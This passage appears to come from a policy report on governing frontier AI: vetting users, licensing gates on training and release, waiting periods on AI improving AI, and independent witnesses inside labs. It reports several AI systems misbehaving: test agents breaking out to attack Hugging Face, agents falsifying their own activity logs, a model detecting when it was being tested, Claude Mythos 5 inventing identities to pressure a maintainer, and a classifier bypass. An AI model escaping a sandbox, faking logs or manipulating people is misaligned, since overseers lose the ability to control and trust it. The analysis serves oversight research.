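A skilled security researcher who works alone can apply to Anthropic for Defense Access. Anthropic would ask for a passport or similar document, may also ask for a live selfie, and aims to decide within two days. If approved, the researcher could confirm flaws but not develop exploits, because Red Team Access is for organisations only. To qualify for that, a small firm without the usual accreditations needs a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers. OpenAI asks individuals for proof of identity and a physical security key, and doesn't accept individual applications for Red.

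Companies have some reason to prefer giving access to institutions, which can check their staff's backgrounds and confirm that a system's owner has agreed to a test. But this excludes researchers who have no employer, however good they are. An authority could let a university, or the company whose software is being tested, sponsor an independent researcher's application and take responsibility for it.

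The second case is a trusted partner whose account is stolen. Something close to this happened to Mythos Preview. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private chat group got into the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used the access this gave them to guess where the model was. They reportedly still had access to the model about two weeks later, although Anthropic could have cut them off if it had known. David Lindner, a security executive, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access.

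Suppose each authorised user has a 0.1% chance per year of losing control of an account, independently of the others. The chance of at least one loss in a year is then about 2.5% among 25 users and over 99% among 5,000. Anthropic now allows each organisation at most 25 users in its highest class and 75 in the next, which limits the damage from any one careless partner. But 200 organisations with 25 users each would have 5,000 users in total. Anthropic's rules on short-lived access keys, company-controlled devices and background checks should lower the risk per user. Limiting the total number of users in a class across all organisations would also help.

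The US directive of June 2026 barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Dean Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, puts foreign nationals at up to half of the research staff at frontier laboratories, so a rule like this could remove many of the people who test and repair a model's safeguards. A government may worry that another state could pressure its citizens abroad, but background checks on the few people who need the unfiltered model would address that worry more precisely than a nationality rule. Such a rule is also of little use if a company cannot check people's nationality.

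The last case is a classifier that somebody bypasses. Fable 5's classifiers were the main barrier between the public and the abilities reserved for Glasswing partners, so a universal jailbreak would have given the public those abilities too. The bypass that led to the directive was much smaller, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same code. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had a commercial interest in putting the model back on sale. However, US government testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

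Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more ordinary programming work. A method that works once in 100 tries still has about a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent tries. Someone therefore has to notice the failed attempts and close the account, and the traffic that Anthropic keeps can be used for this. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have proposed scoring a bypass by how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works on, how easily an attacker could use it and how easy it is to find. A regulator could use such a score to decide whether a bypass calls for a repair or for withdrawing the model from public use.

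### Favours and commercial advantage

Whoever decides who gets access to a capability can use that power to favour some companies over others. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and competitors without the model were at a disadvantage. Three other partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Anthropic may have chosen these companies because an attack on any of them could hurt an enormous number of people, but an excluded competitor had no way to check whether that was the reason.

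Countries can be left out too. When Fable 5 returned worldwide in July, Mythos 5 was still limited to US organisations that the US government had approved, so a German water company could not have gained access by improving its security. The Decoder found it unclear whether the EU would be included.

The usual reply is that access should depend on published criteria, with a right of appeal. Anthropic's October rules meet much of the first requirement. They list the evidence for each class and give target times for most decisions, and an applicant who qualifies only for a lower class gets that one in the meantime. OpenAI states that buying its products does not guarantee access. Published criteria can still favour large organisations, because certificates and audits cost money. Anthropic has also created a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's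 *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). These credits pay for using a model but don't help anyone qualify for it.

Neither company offers a real appeal. An applicant whom Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic makes that decision too. It can also withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. In a proper appeal, the applicant would get written reasons and a decision from someone outside the company. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best place for work like Glasswing's. Such a body would need access to secret information when a government had objected to an applicant, and it would have to decide quickly. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, so a company that won its appeal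 after a year might do so after its competitors' advantage had ended.

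## Requiring permission before training, internal use or release

Unlike vetting users, which limits who can use an existing model, a permission requirement can apply before a company has built the model. Lawmakers choose one or more points in development or release, called gates, that a developer may not pass without permission. At each gate, the developer must present evidence that justifies going ahead.

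### What lawmakers have to settle

A permission requirement has no effect until the developer reaches the first gate, meaning the first point at which it needs permission. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of American options, discusses gates before training, before publishing a model's weights and before offering access through a programming interface. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) would start earlier, with the data centre, because another country could steal a model from a poorly secured data centre before the developer released it. Neither proposes a separate gate for internal use, although a company can now do a lot with a model it never releases.

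Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government be able to block or reverse a model's release. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wanted the government to be able to block training and internal deployment too. His scheme requires tests beforehand, but a tested model could apparently proceed unless the government objected.

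What a developer must prove depends on when it needs permission. Before training, it can only show that its forecast is reasonable, that its security is good and that it could stop the training run. Before release, it can fairly be asked to show that the model is safe enough for the people who will use it.

The standard for granting permission should set a ceiling on the risk and state how confident the authority must be that the risk is below it. The standard of proof in most civil lawsuits, more likely than not, would be far too weak, since a developer could meet it with a 49% chance of disaster. Meeting a strict ceiling can take extensive testing. To be 95% confident that a filter fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a developer needs about 3,000 independent tests with no failures, and the tests have to resemble what attackers will really try.

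The authority also needs a deadline, and lawmakers have to decide what happens if it misses one. If undecided applications are approved automatically, a dangerous model can get through because the staff were busy, but if they are refused automatically, an understaffed office can halt an industry without deciding anything. Suppose an authority can examine two applications a month and receives three. After a year it has a backlog of 12, or six months' work. If applications were instead approved automatically after a month, a third would go through unexamined. A sensible compromise might be automatic approval for small changes to an approved model and automatic refusal for a model at a new capability level.

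Mark and Scher think that American courts would probably accept an approval scheme, but that Congress would have to pass a law to create one. They worry more that ordinary agency procedure is too slow for AI.

An authority can also attach conditions to its approval. Smith suggests secure facilities, programmes to catch malicious insiders, regular tests during training, and monitoring after release. An authority could also restrict a model to one access class. Someone has to be able to check each condition, because otherwise the authority is relying on the developer's promise to comply.

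### From a planned training run to a release

Suppose a company plans a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In January it notifies the authority and applies for permission to train. In its application, the company describes the computing, the data and the security of the site, forecasts the finished model's capability level, and lists the test results that would make it stop. In one version of Smith's scheme, the owner of the data centre already has its own licence. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers.

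The authority approves the run on condition that the company sends checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model, to outside testers. AI:FAR's *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint*, a flow chart from a research programme at Cambridge University, includes a similar step. Developers train larger and larger models until they reach the planned size, sending checkpoints to outside evaluators and logging them with a national regulator. On one branch of the chart, they stop development, report to the regulator and fund research into the behaviour that worried them.

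In April a checkpoint turns out to be much better at hacking than the company forecast. The permission covered a model at a lower capability level, so training stops. The company moves the weights to a more secure cluster, improves its monitoring and submits a new forecast, and the authority allows training to resume.

By July the model is finished, and the company asks for permission to test it internally without filters. To get it, the company has to show that its sandbox would hold even if the model tried to get out. The authority decides this quickly because it needs the results too. The company also asks to let its staff use the model in their daily work. The authority agrees, provided that the company monitors this use and doesn't let the model help build its successor.

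In September the company applies to release the model to the public. The application rests on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim might be that public access will not significantly help anyone attack a power grid. The company supports it with three narrower claims, each of which needs its own evidence: the filters stop nearly all requests for such help, staff catch people who keep trying, and thieves cannot steal the unfiltered version. The authority's testers focus on the filters, which look weakest, and find a universal jailbreak in ten days.

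The safety case has failed for public release. The company applies again to give the model only to vetted defenders, so that its argument depends on the vetting and much less on the filters. The authority approves this for six months. The company will need a new safety case with better filters to release the model to the public. It would need a far stronger one to publish the weights, because that safety case could not rely on filters or monitoring.

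### Drugs and aircraft

Most proposals for licensing AI borrow from an existing regulator. One model is American drug approval, which requires permission at several stages. After early laboratory research, a company needs permission to begin trials on people, and it must complete them before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the company may sell the drug. Monitoring continues after the drug goes on sale. Mark and Scher like this model because developers would deal with the regulator at every stage, which should mean fewer surprises after approval.

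The most useful part of drug regulation to copy is the requirement for permission before human trials, since it applies while the product is still experimental. It corresponds roughly to requiring permission before a model is used internally. But people in a drug trial have agreed to take part and bear most of the risk, whereas Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. A drug also has a stated disease and dose, so the regulator knows what to test. A general-purpose model has neither, and people misusing it will look for whatever the tests missed. Drug approval is also slow. Amodei puts the typical time for a drug to get through the FDA or its European counterpart at seven to eight years, by which time an AI model would be long obsolete.

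He prefers the comparison with aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate, which approves the design of an aircraft and all its parts, and a production certificate, which allows the manufacturer to build copies of that design. An authority could similarly certify a trained model together with its filters and monitoring, and withdraw the certificate after an accident. Aircraft certification fits AI better than drug approval does, because engineers can change the design and apply again.

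The production certificate has almost no use in AI, since copies of a model's weights are identical. Deployments differ in their tools, prompts and further training, which customers can change after approval. Aircraft engineers can calculate the load at which a wing will break, but nobody can work out from a model's weights everything it will do. Some users of a public model also want to cause harm, whereas an aircraft usually has a trained pilot who wants to land safely.

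Mark and Scher also describe nuclear licensing, in which a company needs one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. This may be the closest match for the most dangerous models, because the danger begins well before anyone sells them. Amodei expects that AI may come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but he would not regulate it that way yet.

### Three licences or five scores

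The campaign group ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* turns these ideas into three licences:

- A developer needs a training licence for any model that takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and must submit a plan for reducing the risks, including how it would shut the system down.
- A cloud company or data centre needs a compute licence if it runs at more than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and must track its hardware and identify its customers.
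- A developer that builds an application on a licensed model needs an application licence, which is automatic if the application adds no significant capability.

The compute licence covers even small data centres. A data centre at the threshold of 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would need more than three years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. If each chip completes 400 trillion useful operations a second, 250 chips are enough to reach the threshold. A low threshold makes it harder to split a training run among several small sites, but the authority would have to license many data centres that could never train a frontier model alone.

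In ControlAI's American version, a company seeking an application licence must also declare the purpose and sector. This is meant to stop it from building a dangerous general-purpose model and seeking approval only for one harmless use. Declaring a purpose makes sense for a medical chatbot, but less so for an assistant that millions of people use for everything, because its developer would most likely list every sector.

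ControlAI would also prohibit some capabilities outright, whatever the model's size. No system could surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape its intended environment or improve other AI systems, and developers could not build systems that lack a safety case. The regulator could revoke licences, delete systems and pursue criminal charges. Read literally, the ban on AI systems improving other AI systems would make some mundane work a crime. Amodei points out that companies have for years used models for tasks like writing code to filter training data.

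Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, tries to replace much of this judgement with arithmetic. His AI Deployment Authorisation Score is really five scores, each from 0 to 100, for risk, alignment (how well the system's behaviour matches what people intend), externality (its effects on third parties), control and auditability. An authority sets minimum scores for each country and field of use, and the system must reach all of them:

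approve if *R* ≥ *τ*<sub>R</sub>, *A* ≥ *τ*<sub>A</sub>, *E* ≥ *τ*<sub>E</sub>, *C* ≥ *τ*<sub>C</sub> and *T* ≥ *τ*<sub>T</sub>

Here *T* is the score for auditability and each *τ* is a minimum. Suppose a hospital's system scores 92, 88, 81, 74 and 90, and every minimum is 75. Its average is 85, but it fails because it scored only 74 for control. For safety-critical uses, each score minus its margin of error must also reach the minimum, so a control score of 78 with a margin of 5 would fail. The outcome is approval, approval with conditions, or denial. An approved system gets a digitally signed certificate, which expires and can be revoked by the authority. Saparning hopes that insurers will refuse to cover systems without one.

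Requiring a minimum on every score is a good idea, since excellent record-keeping shouldn't make up for a broken off switch. The scores are much less convincing. Saparning defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, yet a system needs a *high* risk score to pass, so the scale must run backwards, and he doesn't explain how. He also doesn't specify the tests that would produce the numbers. Someone would have to decide whether a system's control deserves a 74 or a 76, which is the same judgement an official would make without the score. He would regulate only deployment, because he thinks harm comes from operating a system, not from training it, but OpenAI's prototype did its damage during testing.

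### A wait before a model may build the next

Amodei's November essay includes a simpler gate aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* mentions findings by METR that Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

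On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed that the law should require companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. An agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version.

Suppose a company takes 120 days to build each model, uses every new model to build the next, and does no useful work while it waits for permission. A 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 50%, to 180 days, and reduce the company's output from about three models a year to two. A 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 75%, to 210 days, and reduce output to slightly fewer than two models a year.

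During a waiting period, the company's researchers would carry on with the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect using a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. They found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by about four months in total, or roughly two full waits. The effect is small because the best model already in use is only slightly worse than the new one.

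Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, reached similar figures in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The real delay could be shorter, because he generously assumed that the wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. The two estimates are not independent, because both come from the same group's modelling. Both are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wrote in September could greatly reduce the risk.

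The waiting period is still attractive because officials would only have to know when a company finished a model and whether its researchers were using it, which is much easier than judging a safety case. But the company does not have to prove that its model is safe, and after 60 days it may use even a dangerous one unless the agency extends the wait. A company could also improve its model in many small steps and argue that none of them was significant. Lifland supports a waiting period but wants a longer one, and he sees more promise in capping the computing power that companies use for AI research.

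OpenAI proposed a different requirement on the same day. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI's leaders want limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with safeguards in place before a system crosses each threshold. A developer could proceed once it had the safeguards, however long they took to build.

### A release decision with uncertain odds

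An authority may have to decide whether a company can release a model now or must spend three more months testing it. If early release would bring $0.5 billion in benefits but add a 0.1% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, the expected cost would be 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion. This is twice the benefit, so the authority should refuse early release.

The company then adds cheap safeguards that make the disaster five times less likely. The chance falls to 0.02% and the expected cost to $0.2 billion. Early release is now worth $0.3 billion more than it costs, so the authority should approve it.

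But nobody knows that the original chance was 0.1%. Suppose the experts can agree only that it lies between 0.01% and 1%.

| Chance before the safeguards | Expected cost without them | Expected cost with them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.1 billion | $0.02 billion |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 1% | $10 billion | $2 billion |

With the safeguards, early release is worthwhile if the original chance was below 0.25%, but the experts can't tell whether it was. The decision therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. If the company must prove that the benefit exceeds the expected harm, the model is not released, because the company can't rule out a 1% chance. If the authority must prove the opposite, the model is released on the same evidence, because the authority can't rule out 0.01%.

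Averaging over the range doesn't really help. If every chance between 0.01% and 1% is equally likely, the average is about 0.5%, and early release with the safeguards has an expected cost of about $1 billion, which is more than the benefit. If the chance is instead spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that it is as likely to lie between 0.01% and 0.1% as between 0.1% and 1%, the average is about 0.21% and the expected cost is $0.43 billion, just under the benefit. Neither assumption is obviously wrong, so somebody would still have to choose between them.

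Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written by two longtime critics of apocalyptic environmental claims, attacks this kind of number. It argues for examining the pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions behind seemingly precise estimates. This is good advice for an authority. An applicant who claims a fivefold reduction should have to explain which step of an attack the safeguards block, and an official who fears a 1% chance should be able to describe how the disaster would happen. That might narrow the range of estimates, but probably not enough to make the burden of proof irrelevant.

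### The argument for licensing and its critics

The argument for requiring permission has four premises:

1. A frontier model could do harm that nobody can undo.
2. Lawsuits come too late to prevent it.
3. Developers left to themselves will take too much risk.
4. A public authority can judge the risk well enough to improve on their decisions.

If any of them is false, the argument fails.

Mark and Scher contrast AI with aviation when discussing irreversible harm. The FAA was created after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, in what was then the deadliest aviation accident. Regulators could learn from the crash because the damage was limited, but they might not get that chance with a system more intelligent than people. Breakthrough Journal replies that new risks usually turn out to be much like old ones and need less sweeping remedies than those predicting catastrophe believe,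 so cybersecurity and ordinary engineering may provide most of the protection. This seems right for many cyberattacks, after which people can restore their systems and fix the flaw, but wrong for an engineered pathogen or the published weights of a dangerous model. The possibility of irreversible harm therefore supports licensing at the highest capability levels, but gives little reason to license every large model.

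Liability can prevent harm too, because a company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to avoid it. This is a serious objection to the second premise, and liability works well for harms that a company can afford. But a company worth $200 billion can pay for only a fifth of a trillion-dollar disaster. A 0.1% chance of that disaster has an expected cost of $0.2 billion to the company and $1 billion to society. If early release has a total benefit of $0.5 billion and the company collects all of it, the company makes money on average by releasing a model that costs society more than it is worth. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that regulation should add to liability without replacing it, and agrees.

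Competition makes companies discount the risk further. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, describes how a company that holds back for a week gives its rivals time to win customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework even allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Amodei's answer is a "Race to the Top". He writes that candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in that practice. Reputation probably improves practices that are cheap and visible, but it is much less likely to make a company give up months of revenue for a danger its customers can't see. Amodei himself says that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution.

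The fourth premise is the weakest. Smith noted in 2024 that expertise in machine learning was concentrated in companies and universities, which left regulators short of it. Testing has since become less reliable. According to Rodriguez, safety testers found that OpenAI's Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested. They told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. Mowshowitz doubts that a law could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game. Lifland accepts that the judgements will be contested, but he would rather officials made them than companies, which have a stake in the answer. This is reasonable, because officials at least have no commercial reason to release a model when nobody can tell whether it is safe.

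Dean Ball objects to licensing for reasons that better tests would not address. He doubts that one body could handle the whole range of risks from a general-purpose technology, expects both the AI industry and its opponents to put political pressure on that body, and thinks licensing concentrates too much power over something so fundamental. Amodei would limit the scope to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. This largely answers the objection about scope but does little about political pressure, because an official could still favour a friendly company when judging its cybersecurity. Amodei asks for protections against favouritism but has only sketched them. Smith adds that heavy requirements could entrench a few powerful companies.

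Ball would have private organisations check whether companies' claims about their safeguards are true, in something like an audit. This would spread power more widely and use expertise that governments lack. But he does not propose letting the verifiers refuse permission, so a company could publish a bad result and still release the model.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, has published a case for regulating companies instead of models. Such a rule could apply to any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research, and could cover its security, its testing and its internal use of every prototype. Lawmakers would not need a new threshold each time training methods changed, and small firms would be exempt. But a careful company can still build a dangerous model, and a small firm can add dangerous abilities to someone else's open-weight model.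 A company licence would suit everyday decisions, such as whether a sandbox is good enough for a test, because there are too many for an authority to approve individually. The company would then need separate permission only for models it expects to reach the highest capability levels.

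## Independent witnesses to training, testing and release decisions

An authority that attaches conditions to a permission must check whether the developer is keeping them. It cannot rely only on the developer's reports, because the developer may not know what is happening, as OpenAI did not during the attack on Hugging Face. A witness is a person or device, independent of the developer, that observes an activity and can attest to what happened. Chips that record what a data centre ran could do some of this, but most proposals rely on people.

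### How a witness differs from an evaluator or an inspector

| Role | When they look | How they get access | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness | While the work is going on | By agreement or by law | Attest to what happened |
| Evaluator | Once there is a model to test | The developer supplies the model | Report test results |
| Auditor | Afterwards | The developer opens its records | Report whether the records support its claims |
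| Inspector | Whenever the law allows | By legal right | Demand evidence and sometimes order changes |
| Whistleblower | While employed there | Already inside | Tell an authority or the public |

The main advantage of a witness is being able to ask questions while the work is under way. An evaluator could have measured how well OpenAI's prototype hacked, and METR and Redwood Research reconstructed the break-in a month later, as auditors would. But only someone watching the test could have asked on 27 June why the test was continuing after an alarm. An employee might have blown the whistle, but an authority can't count on that because whistleblowers often risk their careers.

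The roles can overlap. An inspector stationed permanently in a laboratory would be a witness with legal powers.

### What a witness has to see

Training logs let a witness check whether a run is using the computing power and data the developer declared. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that agents in OpenAI's tests falsified the logs of their own activity, so training logs must come from a system that the models can't alter. A witness also needs the full test transcripts, because a score alone doesn't show whether an agent cheated to get it.

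Internal use matters because a company's best models may be unreleased. In its system card for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic estimated that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. METR later estimated 1.9, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this figure was higher because METR included new models that Anthropic had not yet released. An evaluator with access only to the public models would have missed part of the acceleration.

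A record that a test went ahead can easily omit that an engineer objected, so a witness should be able to read objections and talk to staff without a manager in the room.

A witness who reports only to the company adds little beyond what the company's own safety team provides. The reports should also go to a public authority, and someone other than the company should pay for them. It is harder to decide whether a witness should be able to stop anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no laboratory that had said who outside the company has that power.

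### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the best evidence so far of what an outsider with good access can learn. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October 2026, a team equal to about two and a half full-time people studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, headcount, benchmark scores and the use of AI.

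It measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

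Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic employees claimed that the best internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. According to Infobae, METR treated this as very weak evidence because the staff had put little effort into answering informal polls, and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

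METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact anything non-public and removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so outsiders can't check it. METR kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

Even so, METR learned things that the public could not. In August Anthropic stated in a public risk report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that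 the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

An outside reader can also catch simpler mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR thought the evidence in the report was inadequate and accepted the report's conclusion only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

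Anthropic controlled the terms of the work throughout. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. A company with that control can also decline to show outsiders its next model. Developers can likewise refuse government testers whose access depends on agreements with them.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said METR's project was separate from the embedded evaluators the company has promised. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a laboratory with roughly the access of an employee. The project is therefore good evidence that such access can reveal important facts, but much weaker evidence that a permanent team would stay independent.

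METR and Redwood have also spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents, and they found some. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. Independent witnesses therefore need the right to return and check any fixes a developer reports.

### The proposals in *Who Can Say No?*

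Rosenbacke and colleagues want someone inside each company and someone outside it to have the power to refuse. Inside the company, every consequential decision would have a written record with a named owner. The record would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo it, and what happened afterwards. The company would have to write the first parts of the record before acting. The challenger's pay and promotion could not depend on the decision going through, which would be difficult to arrange in a company whose staff own shares.

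An outside supervisor would read the full record, while the public would get a summary that named the owner but not the challenger. If the decision turned out badly, reviewers would ask whether the owner had disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings in writing. A reasonable decision with a bad outcome would be defensible. If such a record had been required on 27 June, OpenAI would have had to name the person who let the test continue and give that person's answer to the alarm.

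The supervisor would be a team inside the laboratory with an employee's access. All participating laboratories would pay into a common fund, run by an independent body, so that none of them paid its own supervisor directly. No contributor could provide more than 20% of that body's money, so it would need at least five contributors. A concern would go to a named senior person at the laboratory, then to the board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step.

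At the top of this path, someone who does not report to the chief executive could stop any action on a short, published list: starting a training run above a set amount of compute, releasing a model above a set capability level, or letting autonomous agents work outside a sandbox. The list should also include continuing a test after an alarm, because agents can get out without anyone deciding to let them out, as happened at OpenAI in July.

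The paper also recommends that laboratories publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. METR's assessment shows why the comparison matters, because Anthropic finished at least one more training run, and probably two, during the eleven weeks that METR was studying its progress. If each review ends after the next model is ready, unanswered questions accumulate, which the paper calls review debt. A laboratory would therefore state in advance which checks it must complete before taking the next step.

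Nobody has tried this proposal on AI. The paper supports it with fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to the two keys needed to launch a nuclear missile, but says these are "not evidence" that the arrangements would transfer. Three authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

Bank supervision is the most useful of the comparisons, because a bank supervisor also works inside a company that knows more than the supervisor does. New York's banks supervised one another under a private agreement long before a law required it, so supervision of laboratories could realistically start with a contract. But the Swiss regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years without using its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. A supervisor with the power to stop a laboratory may be just as reluctant to use it.

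A common fund would also only partly solve the problem of independence. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no compensation for its work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic therefore had no fee to withhold, but it could still refuse METR access in future, and METR acknowledges that it might lose access if it criticises redactions. A guaranteed right of access would probably do more for METR's independence than a new source of money.

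### A breach at night, a job offer and a disagreement

Suppose a witness sees agents break out of a test at two in the morning and is only allowed to write a report. If the senior person, the board and the independent body each had 24 hours to respond in turn, the decision could take three days, which is as long as the attack on Hugging Face lasted.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only the independent body can extend. This seems right for tests, where a mistaken halt wastes a few hours of work. Halting a model that hospitals are using is riskier, so the witness's emergency power could at first cover only tests and other internal work.

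Independent witnesses also have to cover nights and weekends. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays. METR's whole team at Anthropic was smaller than that. A permanent witness would need more staff, or automatic alarms that the laboratory cannot switch off.

A witness may also hope to work for the laboratory. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. That was a sensible response, but a witness who still hopes for an offer has a reason to be lenient and may not tell anyone about that hope.

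Rosenbacke and colleagues would require a cooling-off period before a supervisor could work for the laboratory. This would deter some good candidates, because people who understand frontier models have few other places to work. Paying former supervisors from the common fund during the wait would help.

Honest witnesses can also disagree. A rule requiring a company to stop when its progress sped up by a factor of 1.5 would be triggered by METR's figure of 1.9 but not by its figure of 1.4, although both came from the same team. METR's staff also had some disagreements among themselves. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, goes further than its formal review and thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

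The authority should choose the method before anyone sees the results, as medical researchers do when they register a trial. That would settle disputes about which number to use. If the witnesses still disagreed about what they had seen, the authority could act on the more worrying account for a fixed period while a third person examined the evidence. The record should include both accounts, because a merged report could hide the disagreement.

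### More access and more leaks

Companies reasonably object that every extra person with access can leak or lose a secret. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions on these grounds, arguing that publishing what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the danger METR was worried about. This is a good argument for keeping some evidence from the public, but a much weaker one for keeping it from witnesses.

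Suppose 500 employees know a secret, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in a year is about 39.4%. Adding ten witnesses who are each as likely to leak as an employee raises it to 40.0%.

The calculation understates one risk of using witnesses. A witness may work with many laboratories, as METR has with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so a thief who got into its files might find several companies' secrets. Witnesses should therefore read sensitive material on the laboratory's own machines and take no copies. They rarely need to handle a model's weights, the most dangerous thing to lose. Using a separate team for each laboratory would reduce the risk further, but would make it harder to notice that two companies had the same problem.

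Outside testers can cause accidents too. Bot Mutiny relays Anthropic's account of a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to press a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. Anyone who runs a dangerous model, including a government tester, needs a sandbox as good as the one required of the developer.

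An authority could have its own staff read the full report, including the redacted evidence, under a duty of secrecy. They could test METR's reasoning and publish whether they agreed with it, without revealing the roadmap to competitors.

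## Orders to stop a system or a training run

A witness who sees a test going wrong can do little more than report it unless somebody has the power to stop the work. For that power to be used well, the company has to know exactly what to switch off, a court has to be able to check the reasons, and somebody has to decide when the work may start again.

### The parts of an order

| Part | What it settles |
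|---|---|
| Trigger | Which event or finding allows someone to issue the order |
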